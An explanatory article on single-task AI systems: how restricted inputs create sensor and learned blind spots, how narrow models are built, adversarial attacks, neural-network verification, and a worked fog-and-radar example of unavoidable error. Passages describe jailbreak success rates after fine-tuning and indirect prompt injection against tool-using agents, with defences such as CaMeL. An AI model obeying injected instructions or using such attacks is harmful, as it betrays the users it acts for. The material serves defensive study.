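# Single-task AI systems with restricted inputs: robustness and blind spots compared with general perception

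## What is a single-task system with a restricted input?

A single-task system is an AI system that gives one fixed kind of answer, such as a label, a move or an alert. Many of these systems also have a restricted input, which means they receive only one kind of data, in a fixed format. A Go program takes a board position and returns a move. One type of collision-avoidance network for aircraft takes five numbers about a nearby plane and returns a turn advisory. Such systems are usually contrasted with general multimodal models, which learn from text, images and often sound or video, and perform many tasks on request.

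*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that systems which predict or classify still dominate industrial use. Most single-task systems belong to that group. Restricting their input keeps out data that could mislead them, but also data that could reveal a problem.

### Two separate restrictions

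People often use "narrow AI" to describe two design decisions, one about the system's task and one about its channel. A channel is a kind of input that reaches the system, such as camera images, radar returns, audio or a board position. Eight cameras on one car count as one channel because they all provide the same kind of input.

| System | Task | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Go program | Choose a move | Board position |
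| Camera-and-radar detector | Report objects ahead | Camera images, radar returns |
| Camera-only driving system | Steer and set speed, with many smaller jobs behind that | Camera images |
| General multimodal model | Whatever the user requests | Text, images, often sound or video |

The camera-and-radar detector has as narrow a task as the Go program, but it is a fusion system because it combines two sensors. The camera-only driving system is harder to classify. It counts as single-task here because its output has a fixed form, yet to produce that output it must read signs, track other vehicles and choose a path. A text-only chatbot shows more clearly that the two axes are independent, since it does hundreds of tasks from one channel. Changing a system on one axis also leaves the other unchanged. A language model restricted to Python programming still takes in arbitrary text, and a detector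 with radar added still has the same list of labels.

### From the world to an answer

A classifier that names road signs from a camera image is a single-task system with a restricted input. The sign is a metal object at some distance, in some weather, with a history (a road crew may have put it up yesterday). The camera records only the light that arrives from one direction during a few milliseconds, in three colour bands. The image reflects distance only in the sign's apparent size, and it doesn't record the sign's temperature, its far side, or anything before or after the exposure.

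Preprocessing then fits the image to the model's input format, commonly a square of 224 by 224 pixels. A full high-definition frame has about 2.07 million pixels and the square has 50,176, or about one for every 41 in the frame. Unless an earlier stage crops the frame to the sign, a sign 40 pixels wide shrinks to less than five pixels wide, and its lettering is lost before the image reaches the model.

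The model turns the remaining numbers into one score per label, and it also discards information. Training is mostly meant to teach it what to ignore. For example, a stop sign should get the same label in shade and in sun, so the model learns to ignore the difference in lighting. This becomes a problem when the model has learned to ignore something that matters.

The last part of the system is its fixed set of outputs. The system picks the label with the highest score and discards the other scores. Even a billboard, or a sign from a country the designers never considered, gets a label from the same list. The system can decline to answer and pass the case to a person or another system only if designers add this ability, called abstention. Degradation detection, which is meant to recognize when a dirty or dazzled sensor no longer works well enough, is also absent unless designers add it.

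Let $w$ be the situation in the world, $g$ everything that happens before the model, and $f$ the model. The model receives $x = g(w)$, and the system outputs $f(x)$. A blind spot is a set of situations in which the system errs systematically and gives no sign of it. There are two kinds, one arising in $g$ and the other in $f$.

A sensor blind spot exists where $g(w_1) = g(w_2)$ although the right answers differ. Suppose the five numbers in the collision-avoidance network are the other aircraft's distance, bearing and relative heading, plus the two speeds. A plane in steady flight and a plane whose pilot moved the controls an instant ago produce the same five numbers. No $f$ can be right about both, however much data it is trained on. Despite the name, the definition also covers information lost in preprocessing, so the five-pixel sign is a sensor blind spot even with an excellent camera.

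A model has a learned blind spot when its inputs differ and carry the information it needs, but it has learned not to use that information. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers defeated a sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on road signs. A person looking at the same picture still recognises the sign, so the information was in the pixels.

A sensor blind spot calls for another channel or less destructive preprocessing, while a learned blind spot calls for different data or a different training method. A rough way to tell them apart is to show a competent person exactly what the model receives after preprocessing. If the person answers correctly, the blind spot is learned. A wrong answer is less conclusive, because models sometimes pick up patterns that people miss.

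### Three ways to build one

Engineers can build a single-task system by training a network from random weights on data for that task. They can also adapt a general model, or prune one by deleting parts of it and retraining what is left.

Adaptation takes two common forms. In fine-tuning, training continues on data for the narrow task. Engineers often freeze the backbone, the large pretrained part that turns an input into a list of features, and train only a small "head" that turns features into labels. In distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a large "teacher" network.

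Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) write in *On the creation of narrow AI* that fine-tuning is the usual way to make a domain-specific model. They ask whether this is only for convenience, or whether some narrow skills are hard to learn without broad training.

Their main experiment uses an artificial parity task. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The network receives 64 task bits and four control bits, and each control bit points to its own group of four task bits. With one control bit on, the right answer is the parity of that group. With all four on, the right answer is the parity of all sixteen bits, which is the narrow skill the experimenters wanted. Sixteen-bit parity is hard to learn directly. Any fifteen of the bits reveal nothing about the answer, so a nearly complete solution scores no better than chance and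 training has no partial success to build on.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four small problems and the large one. Twenty-seven learned the large problem within two billion samples, typically within the first 200 million. Another 40 networks trained on the large problem alone, and none learned it.

The likely explanation is that the first layer computes the four small parities and the second layer combines them, so the network never has to process all sixteen bits at once. Results on depth partly fit this explanation. Networks with one hidden layer instead of two learned more slowly, and 19 of 40 succeeded. Since that many succeeded without a second hidden layer, broad data must also help in some way that does not depend on stacking layers.

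The experiment shows that a narrow skill can require broad training, but not how common such skills are in real tasks. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived. They also point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a broad corpus of text, and that the strongest Go programs learned from games of Go. The evidence therefore does not support the broader claim that narrow systems need general models.

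Pruning a general model did best in their comparisons. The goal of one test was a small network that classifies handwritten even digits with 97% accuracy. At a given size, pruned networks reached that accuracy with fewer examples than distilled networks or networks trained from scratch, and only aggressive pruning reached it consistently with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. In the other test, predicting Python code, they pruned and retrained Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model from Meta. Pruning again beat both alternatives, though they describe this finding as tentative. These comparisons count the data used for narrowing but not the data used to train the general model, so the advantage applies only when a general model is already available.

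They also found that, after enough retraining, deleting random parts of the language model worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. If the skill had its own set of neurons, random deletion ought to have done more lasting damage. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found that skills were more localized in attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between positions in a text. Switching off as few as five heads cut performance on a skill such as arithmetic by up to 60% and left unrelated tasks largely intact. But the model performed poorly when they kept those heads and switched off most of the others. The heads are necessary for the skill but far from sufficient, so an engineer can't isolate the skill by keeping only those heads.

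How well pruning works also depends on the type of answer a system must give. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) reports that pruning stays effective for non-generative tasks but carries substantial risks for generative ones, which favors systems that only have to pick a label. The pruning method matters even more. In *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models* (2025), an unpruned Llama model averaged 59.8 on a group of specialist tests. Pruning tailored to the speciality lowered the average to 53.2, while three other pruning methods lowered it to between 19.4 and 34.5.

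A system narrowed in one of these ways may still have abilities outside its task. Michaud and colleagues pruned the parity networks as far as they could while keeping one skill, but a little retraining often brought back part of another skill they had meant to remove. An extra training penalty that pushes whole groups of weights towards zero prevented this in these networks. They did not test their digit and Python models outside the narrow domain, so it is unknown what else those models can still do.

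Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, show that the abilities a model keeps after specialisation matter, because specialising it can make it less safe outside its speciality. They fine-tuned small language models on medical instructions and then asked harmful questions. In a Llama model with three billion parameters, the share of harmful questions that succeeded rose from 2.0% to 9.0% on one test set. With jailbreaks, which are rewordings designed to get around safety training, it rose from 18.1% to 60.3%.

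Their alternative trains the model towards random output on text that it generates itself, while ordinary fine-tuning preserves its medical skill. When the output for a request is close to random, the system abstains by returning a fixed refusal. The jailbreak success rate fell to 0.1%, and the average score on medical multiple-choice questions was slightly above the original model's. However, the model loses its other abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which lists limited generality among the ways to avoid hazardous capabilities, notes a milder loss from unlearning in general, which sacrifices some positive uses.

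### Accidents, attacks and two kinds of accuracy

Natural failures happen without an attacker. Their most common cause is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. For example, a sign classifier trained on dry summer roads might be used in snow. Designers try to limit this problem by specifying an operating domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work.

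In a deliberate attack, someone searches for a way to make the system fail. The standard tool is the adversarial example, an input altered so that a model gives a wrong answer, often by a change too small for a person to notice. A system's attack surface is all the ways an outsider can influence what it receives. Vassilev and colleagues include only attacks in their taxonomy, not ordinary flaws such as inaccuracy, but in practice the two overlap, since an attacker can exploit a weakness that snow would also have exposed.

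Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and observe answers. Still, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Gray-box attackers fall in between. White-box attacks rely on strong assumptions, and researchers run them mainly to find out how badly a system can fail.

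This is why one accuracy figure is not enough. Average accuracy is the share of correct answers on inputs drawn from some distribution $D$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=y\}\big].$$

Worst-case accuracy lets an opponent pick the most damaging change $\delta$ to each input, up to a size limit $\epsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\Big].$$

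An input counts as correct in the second formula only if no permitted change to it causes an error. Testing with one attack gives only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because a better attack may cause errors on more inputs. Vassilev and colleagues describe how stronger attacks have repeatedly defeated defences that had looked sound.

### What a narrow system inherits from its backbone

If a single-task system is built on a public backbone, attackers can download a large part of it, even if the owner keeps the head, the training data and the outputs secret. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) note in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* that developers now routinely use the same vision backbone for classification, depth estimation, image retrieval and other applications.

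Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, measured how well keeping part of a detector secret protects it from attack. Each detector had one task, deciding whether an image is real or AI-generated, and consisted of a small head on a frozen backbone. The attacker knew the backbone but nothing about the head, and could change each pixel value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Among images the detector had classified correctly, the attack succeeded on 100% with the backbone CLIP, 99% with Swin and 56% with DINOv2. A white-box attacker, who also knew the head, succeeded on 100%, 100% and 62%, so hiding the head gave little protection.

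The same experiment shows that average and worst-case performance can differ widely. It scored detectors by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake image as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The CLIP detector scored 0.88 on untouched images and 0.00 under attack, because the attack had reversed its ranking of fake and real images.

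This is less striking because the detectors were not especially strong, with a clean score of 0.88, and because the main comparison favoured the attacker. The attacker's substitute head had been trained on the same dataset as the detector, with the same image alterations, although Musso and colleagues report high success under less favourable conditions too. The DINOv2 result also suggests that the choice of backbone matters a good deal.

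A system built from a public backbone can be vulnerable even if the backbone was not kept frozen. Cong, Liu and Wu (2026), in *SW-ProxyCE*, studied decoders for electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. Their attacker had a public EEG encoder and a small set of labelled recordings, but could not inspect or query the private decoder built from that encoder. The altered signals still worked against the private decoder across three tasks and four encoders, including in cases where the owner had retrained the whole network. The attacker must be able to change the digital recording before it reaches the decoder, and many EEG systems would not give an outsider that access. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) treats attacks that survive fine-tuning as the threat a defence must counter.

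Training a system from scratch means there is no public copy of its weights, which gives an attacker less to work with, but the system will probably still share some common weaknesses with other models. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) found that "child" models can inherit weaknesses from a "parent", but it also found substantial damage to models whose backbone differed from the one used to craft the attack. A likely reason, cited by Vassilev and colleagues, is that separately trained models often learn similar boundaries between classes.

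## What does a narrow input protect against?

The four common arguments for keeping a system's input narrow are that it gives an attacker fewer entry points, leaves fewer numbers to alter, makes mathematical proofs about the system feasible, and tends to go with a task small enough to write down exactly. All four are partly right. The proofs are the strongest advantage, but they cover less than the word "proof" suggests.

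### Fewer entry points

The argument about entry points comes from computer security and predates today's AI systems. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) traces much of the insecurity of computers to input formats that don't let a program fully check an input before processing it. The paper's approach, language-theoretic security, treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language, meaning a set of strings with exact rules of membership. A parser should decide whether an input belongs to that set before the program does anything else with it.

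How hard this decision is depends on the format. For the simplest formats, a machine with a small fixed memory can read the input once and always reach a yes or no. A format needs a more powerful parser if one part of the input determines the structure of another, as when a length field gives the number of bytes that follow. Some formats are so expressive that no program can decide in every case whether an input is valid. PDF is an example, partly because a PDF file can contain JavaScript. A malicious file in such a format can make the parser run forever or run computations the attacker chose. Sassaman and colleagues therefore advise designers to choose formats that a parser can always decide, and to use a parser no more powerful than the format requires.

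The collision-avoidance network takes five numbers of fixed length, which is about as simple as an input format gets. A few lines of code can check that exactly five arrived and that each is within its permitted range, and reject anything else before it reaches the network.

A raw colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a simple format too (150,528 values between 0 and 255), but checking it achieves much less. Every array of such values is a valid image, so the check can't stop adversarial examples or other well-formed data that misleads the model. It only protects the software around the model against malformed data.

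A single-task system has no instruction channel because its outputs are fixed. An attacker may get a sign classifier to return a wrong label, which can be dangerous, but cannot make it send an email. A language-model agent, a program in which a language model uses tools such as email or a database, lacks this protection because it receives instructions and data as the same kind of text. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads while working for someone else. With multimodal models, attackers can also hide instructions in images.

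Some recent designs are meant to give agents part of the protection that a classifier has by default. One is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025 and which *CaMeLoT* (2026) builds on. It uses two language models. The planner receives only the user's request and writes a short program that fixes how the agent will use its tools. The other model has no tools and only extracts values, such as a date or an address, from untrusted documents. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and stores each value with a tag that records where it came from and who may read it. Injected text can change the value of a variable, but it cannot give the planner new instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies the design to systems of several agents, where injected text can travel from one agent to the next. There too, anything an agent receives through a tool's output is treated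 as untrusted and does not influence which actions the agent takes.

The model that reads the documents is now in much the same position as a classifier. Removing the instruction channel stops an attacker from giving the system a new task, but the attacker can still feed it false information for its existing one. Suppose a user asks the agent to send a contract to the address in the meeting notes. Someone who can edit the notes can replace the address, and the agent will follow its plan and send the contract to the wrong person. *CaMeLoT* acknowledges that isolation alone may not stop this kind of manipulation. To catch it, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy before each tool call. The policy might, for example, forbid sending contracts to an address from an untrusted source.

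### Fewer numbers to alter

Many attacks change every part of an input slightly, and a narrow input gives them less to work with. Take a model that computes a score from $d$ inputs,

$$s(x) = w\cdot x = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i x_i,$$

with equal weights and a weight vector of length 1, so that each weight is $1/\sqrt{d}$. An attacker who can change each input by at most $\epsilon$ does best to push all of them in the same direction. The score then shifts by

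$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,\epsilon = \epsilon\sqrt{d}.$$

With five inputs, an attacker who coordinates the changes can shift the score by about $2.2\epsilon$. A 224-by-224 colour image has $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ inputs, and the shift is about $388\epsilon$. Random errors of the same size typically shift the score by only about $\epsilon$ in either system, because about half of them raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel.

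*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves that the effect of a small attack on an untrained neural network grows as $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The proof assumes that each neuron's initial weights are set in the usual way, with variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, which keeps the signal equally strong from layer to layer. It does not cover residual connections, the shortcuts around layers that many modern networks have.

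Researchers enlarged small photographs from 32 pixels wide to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, which added no new information. Networks trained on the larger images were just as accurate, but their sensitivity to small changes still grew with the square root of the number of pixels.

The calculation so far omits how large a shift the attacker needs. Suppose two classes differ by an amount $m$ on every input. Their scores then lie $m\sqrt{d}$ apart, and if the boundary is halfway between them, an attack succeeds once $\epsilon$ exceeds $m/2$, whether there are five inputs or 150,528. More inputs make the attack easier only when the gap between the class scores grows more slowly than $\sqrt{d}$. In the experiment with copied pixels, a network could have averaged the copies and lost nothing. Ordinary training did not produce that solution, but adversarial training, in which the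 network learns from attacked images, came close. The tradeoff between accuracy and robustness was then about the same at every image size.

How vulnerable a system is depends on how its data are distributed as well as on the number of inputs. Shafahi and colleagues showed in 2019 that robustness is harder to obtain with more inputs, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that this result assumes, roughly, that the data spread evenly over the input dimensions. Photographs do not meet this assumption, because neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises.

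Shrinking the input can even worsen the trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that adversarial training on about 80,000 real photographs gave a better trade-off at their full width of 256 pixels than on shrunken copies. The extra pixels of a real photograph contain information, and losing it outweighed the benefit of a smaller input.

An attacker's effect also depends on how many inputs they can reach. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) distinguishes the size of the input from the number of directions in which an attacker may change it. In the linear example, an attacker who controls only $k$ of the $d$ inputs can shift the score by $k\epsilon/\sqrt{d}$. One altered number out of five moves it by $0.45\epsilon$, while one altered value in the image moves it by $0.0026\epsilon$. A narrow input therefore makes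 the system depend more on each number it receives. Someone who can falsify a radar reading also has no reason to keep the change small, so the limit $\epsilon$ may not apply. Strong Go programs still have blind spots that opponents can exploit, even though a Go board has only 361 points.

### Proofs about every input in a range

Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. For some networks, a program called a verifier can determine whether a stated property holds for every input in a range, however many there are. The verifier searches for an input that breaks the property. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample, and if it can show that none exists, it has proved the property.

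Most networks in this work combine weighted sums with a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The weighted sums are linear, and *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that standard algorithms handle linear formulas easily. Each ReLU adds a choice between two linear cases. Once the verifier fixes the case for every ReLU, the whole network becomes one linear formula. But 300 ReLUs have $2^{300}$ combinations, about $2 \times 10^{90}$, so a practical verifier has to avoid checking most of them.

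A network with two ReLUs shows how. Let the input $x$ lie between $-1$ and 2, and let

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x-1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

The verifier must prove that $y$ never exceeds 1. A quick first check uses only the ranges of $h_1$ (0 to 2) and $h_2$ (0 to 1), which bound $y$ between $-2$ and 2. This bound is too loose, so the verifier splits the problem on $h_2$. If $x \le 1$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $y = h_1$, which is at most 1. If $x \ge 1$, both ReLUs are active and $y = x - 2(x-1) = 2 - x$, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover every input, so the property holds, and the verifier split once instead of checking four combinations. If the property were that $y$ never exceeds 0.9, the same search could return $x = 1$ as a counterexample.

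*Reluplex* (2017) introduced an early solver that could handle networks about ten times larger than its predecessors could. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) describes it, the solver temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output values to be inconsistent, corrects them as it goes, and splits the problem into cases only when necessary. *DeepSafe* (2017) calls the procedure sound and complete, meaning it never proves a false property and, given enough time, always reaches an answer.

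The test case for Reluplex was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype has 45 small networks, each with five inputs, 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. A network scores each of five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. A property to check might be that "no turn" never has the lowest score when another aircraft is close and straight ahead. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

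These networks are now easy to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of 116 seconds per question, producing 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The number of teams competing also rose, from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to eleven in 2026.

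The overall winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines range estimates with splitting, much as in the small example above. Ladner and colleagues give its results on networks of very different sizes:

| Network | Inputs | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
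| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 2,700–12,000 | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The 18 questions about VGG-16 in the last row were modest. Each concerned small changes to one chosen photograph, and some allowed changes to only a single pixel, so the row is weak evidence that input size no longer matters. The 45 questions in the traffic-sign row also concerned small changes to single photographs, but no tool proved any of them.

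Engineers can train image classifiers to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One such network, which sorts small photographs into ten classes, was right on 57% of ordinary test images. The verifier could guarantee the right answer on 35% when every pixel value was allowed to change by up to 8 steps out of 255. With changes of up to 2 steps, a similar network was right on 84% of ordinary images, and the verifier could guarantee the right answer on 66%.

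Having few inputs also helps because a verifier can split the input ranges themselves. Halving each of five ranges gives 32 smaller boxes to check. Halving each of 150,528 ranges gives $2^{150{,}528}$ boxes, so for images the tools have to split on the network's neurons instead. With few inputs, it is also realistic to check a property across all of them at once. The safety-certificate questions in the table require a property to hold everywhere in a bounded space of two to six dimensions, whereas an image property usually covers only a tiny neighbourhood of one picture.

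### How far to trust the proof

Many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, but a computer rounds each result to a limited number of digits. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last of those digits. If a property holds only by a tiny margin in exact arithmetic, rounding can break it in the program that runs, even when the proof is correct.

In earlier years the competition's organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted a slightly looser version of it, and both answers could count as correct. For 2026 they required a counterexample's input to meet the limits exactly and recomputed its output with one fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count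 against a rival that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise that makes borderline verdicts reproducible, though their meaning still depends on the software.

The objection matters most for properties that hold by only a small margin. A designer can require a margin larger than any plausible rounding error, or use a tool that includes rounding in its estimates. PyRAT's developers say their verifier does this on ordinary processors.

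Ordinary programming errors look like a bigger problem. In the main part of the competition, the organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claim of proof is much harder to check, and in a dispute the organisers accept it unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the small vision transformers, for instance, the tool ACT claimed to have proved all 200 properties, compared with 123 for the winner. Nobody refuted the claim, but the benchmark's designers had removed most properties that have a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose faulty verifiers. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

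### A task small enough to specify

Proving that a system avoids an error requires an exact definition of that error. For an aircraft system with five inputs and five advisories, an engineer can write the definition as a few input ranges and an inequality between the advisories' scores, and a pilot can read it and point out mistakes. No one can define errors this way for a task as open-ended as "answer the user's question helpfully".

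Language-theoretic security makes a similar point about ordinary software. In an SQL injection, an attacker gets a database to run a query that is valid for the database but wrong for the application. A login form might need to look up one user, for example, while the database will accept a request for all of them. Sassaman and colleagues want designers to restrict the database's input language to the queries the application legitimately needs. Designers can do this only if they know what those queries are, which is much easier when the application has one job.

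A narrow task can still lack a formal specification. Reading road signs is narrow, but nobody has a formula that separates images of stop signs from all other images. Image benchmarks therefore use a substitute called local robustness, which applies the condition behind worst-case accuracy to one labelled photograph and requires that no change up to size $\epsilon$ alter its label. A photograph of the same sign in snow usually differs by far more than $\epsilon$, so a proof of local robustness does not cover it.

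One benchmark in the 2026 competition states its property in terms of the scene instead of the pixels. A generator network takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the estimate must be close to the original distance. Joining the two networks reduces the image problem to one with only five inputs. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 questions, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The proofs apply only to images that the generator draws, and a real camera may produce different ones.

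The sentence classifiers in the table have a similar gap. They support safety tasks such as recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model first converts each sentence into numbers, and the classifier receives 30 of them. The property being checked covers a box around the numbers for several rewordings of one sentence. Even after adversarial training, the classifiers mislabelled at least one point in 662 of the 1,080 boxes. These failures may be less serious than the count suggests, since a point in the box need not correspond to any real sentence. However, a proof for a box doesn't cover every rewording of the sentence, because a new one can fall outside the box.

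A proof about a network's individual outputs does not cover their consequences. Whether a turn prevents a collision, for example, depends on how both aircraft move afterwards. The benchmark on safety certificates addresses this by building a model of the system's motion into the network, so the proof applies to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate.

A verifier can prove that a network's output $f(x)$ meets the specification for every input $x$ in some range. Safety requires $f(g(w))$ to be right for every situation $w$ that the aircraft may meet, where $g$ is the step from the world to the input. The proof does not cover $g$. If a faulty sensor reports another aircraft at five kilometres when it is 500 metres away, a fully verified network will return the correct advisory for an aircraft at five kilometres.

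## What can one channel never tell apart?

A sensor has a blind spot when situations that call for different answers produce the same input. A blind spot limits the accuracy of every model that uses the sensor, and the exact formula for this limit does not depend on the model.

### The best any model can do

For an input $x$, let $P(y \mid x)$ be the share of the situations producing $x$ in which $y$ is the right answer. A model gives one answer per input, so the best it can do is pick the answer that is most often right. Averaged over all inputs, this gives an upper limit on accuracy:

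$$\Pr[f(x)=y] \;=\; \sum_x P(x)\,P(y=f(x)\mid x) \;\le\; \sum_x P(x)\,\max_y P(y\mid x).$$

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any model can achieve with a given type of input. Guessing at random does not reduce it, because a less common answer is right less often than the most common one.

More training data or a larger model can improve the estimate of $P(y \mid x)$, but neither changes $P(y \mid x)$ itself. The limit on accuracy shifts only if designers change what information the model receives or the system meets a different mix of situations.

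The formula is hard to apply to a real camera because the exact same image almost never occurs twice, so nobody can count how often each answer was right for that image. Engineers therefore rarely know how much of a system's error is unavoidable. The calculation is possible for a simplified camera.

### An obstacle in fog

Fog can make different scenes look almost identical to a camera. It scatters light on its way to the camera, so the contrast between an object and its background falls exponentially with distance. If a black car has 2% contrast at 100 metres, it has 0.04% at 200 metres in the same fog. On a scale of 256 brightness levels, that is about a tenth of one level, so the image is practically the same with or without the car.

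Now suppose that 2% of the scenes a car meets contain an obstacle. The camera returns a featureless image in 30% of the scenes with an obstacle and in 10% of the clear ones. (These figures are invented.) In 10,000 scenes, the counts are:

| | Obstacle | Clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Featureless image | 60 | 980 | 1,040 |
| Usable image | 140 | 8,820 | 8,960 |
| All scenes | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

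When an image is featureless, the chance of an obstacle is 60 in 1,040, or 5.8%. That is almost three times the usual 2%, so the image carries some information. But "clear" is still right far more often, so the most accurate rule is to answer "clear" every time, which misses all 60 obstacles.

If the model is right about every usable image, its accuracy is 99.4%, the highest possible with this camera, but it still misses 30% of all obstacles. Someone who saw only the accuracy figure would have no reason to suspect the misses.

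Designers could accept lower accuracy and make the car brake at every featureless image. This would catch the 60 obstacles but cause 980 needless stops, lowering accuracy to 90.2%. The trade is worthwhile if missing an obstacle is more than about 16 times as bad as stopping for nothing, which seems plausible for a car at speed. The system still can't tell the two kinds of scene apart, so the designers are only choosing which mistake it makes.

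The most accurate rule also depends on where the car drives. If more than a quarter of scenes had an obstacle, a featureless image would more likely mean an obstacle than a clear road, and the rule would reverse.

The formula also applies to the video a car receives, with $x$ standing for the last few seconds instead of a single frame. A system with memory can keep track of a vehicle that was visible before the fog thickened, but memory can't help with a vehicle that was hidden the whole time.

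People also drive with little more than their eyes, and they manage in fog partly by slowing down. At 50 metres, the black car in the fog example has 14% contrast, which is enough to see it easily. A driver going slowly enough to stop within 50 metres can therefore wait until the car is visible and still avoid hitting it. A camera-only system can do the same, provided it detects that its view is poor.

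### What a radar adds

Automotive radar uses radio waves a few millimetres long, which pass through fog with little loss because the droplets are about a hundredth of a millimetre across. Suppose a radar detects 95% of obstacles and gives a false alarm in 2% of clear scenes. Suppose also that its errors are independent of the camera's, both in scenes with an obstacle and in clear scenes. Among scenes with an obstacle, for example, the radar is no more likely to fail when the camera's image is featureless.

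Of the 60 hidden obstacles, the radar then detects 57. It also gives about 20 false alarms in the 980 clear scenes with a featureless image. After an alarm, the chance of an obstacle is about 74%. The same result follows from multiplying the odds:

$$\frac{0.02}{0.98}\times\frac{0.30}{0.10}\times\frac{0.95}{0.02}\approx 2.9.$$

The factors are the odds before any observation, the evidence from the featureless image and the evidence from the alarm. Odds of 2.9 to 1 mean a 74% chance of an obstacle. If the radar gives no alarm, that chance drops to 0.3%.

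The most accurate rule for featureless images is now to follow the radar. It makes about 23 errors per 10,000 scenes, compared with 60 before, and only three of them are missed obstacles.

On its own, this radar would raise 190 correct alarms and 196 false ones in the full 10,000 scenes, so a system without a camera would be slightly more accurate if it ignored the radar and always reported "clear". The radar is useful alongside the camera because it provides information about the scenes in which the camera provides almost none.

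This result depends heavily on the independence assumption, which could fail if, for example, wet snow covered both sensors at once. If the radar detected less than about a third of the obstacles behind featureless images, with the same rate of false alarms, most of its alarms there would be false, and the most accurate rule would again be to report "clear" for those images.

### Checking a camera with its own images

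Degradation detection lets the system respond to a featureless image by warning that the sensor's input has become too poor to use, which is better than answering "clear" or "obstacle". In the example, a perfect detector would pass 1,040 of the 10,000 scenes to the driver, and the system would classify all the others correctly.

A completely white image is easy to recognise as degraded, but a degraded image that looks like a good one is not. Suppose dust hides a stopped car, and the resulting image matches one of an empty road under a pale sky. A detector that reads the camera's images receives the same $x$ in both situations, so it gives the same output. The driving model fails at the same moment for the same reason, so adding the detector does not remove the blind spot.

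Even when an image shows signs of degradation, the detector needs a threshold. Low sun can push a patch of pixels to their maximum value, so they record no detail. This is harmless if the patch covers only sky but dangerous if it covers a car in the lane ahead, and the pixels look the same in both cases. A detector that warned about every such patch would go off on many sunny days, and drivers would probably learn to ignore it. With a higher threshold, it would give fewer false warnings but miss more real problems.

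A warning also has to come early, because one given a second before a crash leaves the driver almost no time to react. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car covers 28 metres in that second.

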